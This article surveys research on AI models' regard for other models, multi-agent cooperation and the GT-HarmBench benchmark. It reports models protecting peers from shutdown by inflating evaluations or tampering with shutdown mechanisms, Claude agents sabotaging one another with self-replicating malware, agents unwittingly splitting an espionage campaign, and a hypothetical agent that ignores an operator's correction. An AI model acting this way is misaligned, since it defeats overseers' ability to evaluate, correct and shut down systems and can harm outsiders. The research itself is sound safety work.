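When acting as a researcher, Claude was more protective of larger models, and more protective when the user described the project as AI welfare research than as safety research. In experiments with impossible tasks, the five models together added protections in 3% of cases when the purpose was to measure cheating, and in 43% when the user was merely curious to see an agent spiral. The models almost never refused the experiments that Cassel and colleagues consider most valuable for safety, and the researchers saw no covert sabotage. In these tests, regard for other models rarely interfered with important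 safety work.

Cassel and colleagues also cite less reassuring studies. In *Peer Preservation*, all eight models tested took steps to protect another model from shutdown, such as inflating its evaluation or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. An evaluator who checked only whether one agent had helped another would give all eight the highest score.

Cassel and colleagues say repeatedly that they measure *apparent* regard. A model that comforts another may be copying human manners, avoiding anything that looks like distress, or generalizing from its training to be helpful. It may also have detected the test, although models mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of transcripts. The study also doesn't establish that models with more welfare regard are more likely to collude. Researchers could test this by checking whether the models that do most for a struggling peer are also the most likely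 to hide that peer's misconduct.

### When failure to cooperate does harm

Researchers have a good argument for treating cooperation as part of safety. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a codebase but had conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Agents that could negotiate, or stop and ask a human, would have been safer.

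Even well-behaved agents can form a dangerous group. Anderson describes a case in which a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. Each agent could do its part without detecting that the campaign was harmful. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, so a safety evaluation needs multi-agent tests.

But this example also shows why more cooperation isn't always the remedy. Anderson argues that developers have to avoid three failures: poor coordination, conflict and collusion. Training agents to work together may make collusion easier, and training them to resist manipulation may make them more stubborn or aggressive. An agent needs some independence from the group to refuse to join other agents in an attack, and that independence could lower its cooperation score.

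### Is GT-HarmBench a safety test?

The most direct attempt to study prosocial behavior and safety together is *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It started with 1,612 entries from an MIT database of AI risks and used GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect one another. GPT-5.1 then wrote stories that fit these risks into six simple games and graded its own stories for realism and correct structure, which left 1,535 scenarios.

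In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, a defense minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development, while a rival state makes the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the same model make the two choices, and the benchmark's main score is the share of cases in which they reach the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The score averaged 61% across 15 models. It was 62% in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 2,009 scenarios.

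| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |

The models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The average score fell by 10.6 percentage points when the experimenters added the numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories.

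Some failures in the benchmark don't come from selfishness. In Coordination, both players have to pick the same option. In Battle of the Sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option, so two generous players may both give way and fail to match. These two games make up 21% of the scenarios, and players fail in them because they couldn't guess each other's choice. Such failures can be dangerous, for example if two emergency services send their ambulances to the same place, but they aren't evidence of bad intentions.

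In the other games, a high score shows that the models cooperate in stories about safety. For it to show that they also act safely, the cooperative choice must be the safe one. That seems to be true in the weapons scenario, where the alternative is an arms race. But the score includes only the two players' payoffs, so the civilians who might be killed affect it only as far as their deaths matter to the ministers. Cobben and colleagues also tried two other welfare formulas, which agreed with the first in 90% of scenarios, but these also leave out third parties.

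In the human check of the scenarios, two people read 30 of them and tried to identify the game in each. They agreed with each other on 26. This suggests that readers can recognize the structure of the stories, but it doesn't show that the action with the best joint payoff is the one a safety expert would recommend. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model accepts correction, so it measures at most one part of safety.

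Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies by adding agreements, payments or other arrangements to the stories, and the results are useful whatever we call the score. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the score by 31 percentage points. But tools for cooperation can also make a dangerous situation worse. In Chicken, where both players lose badly if neither gives way, models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight ahead. Crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

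### Separating the two

A single score for cooperation and safety would let generosity toward peers make up for harm to outsiders. It would also combine measures that may not agree, since even benchmarks that share a safety label often rank models differently. Some researchers might still prefer a single score because users want both.

A better test would keep the agents' payoffs the same and change only what happens to everyone else. For example, in both versions of the test, the two sellers could each earn 20 if both keep an agreement and 15 if both break it, while a seller who breaks it alone earns 30. In the first version, the agreement is to keep prices high, which costs the buyers 18. In the second, the agreement is to stop dumping waste in a river, which saves the neighbors 18.

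An agent that cares only about its own profit, or only about its partner, has the same incentives in both versions. An agent that also gives enough weight to outsiders would keep the second agreement and refuse the first. The evaluator could then have the operator order the agent to abandon the river agreement while a regulator checks it. If the agent keeps to the agreement anyway, it is prosocial toward its partner and the neighbors but fails the test of correction.
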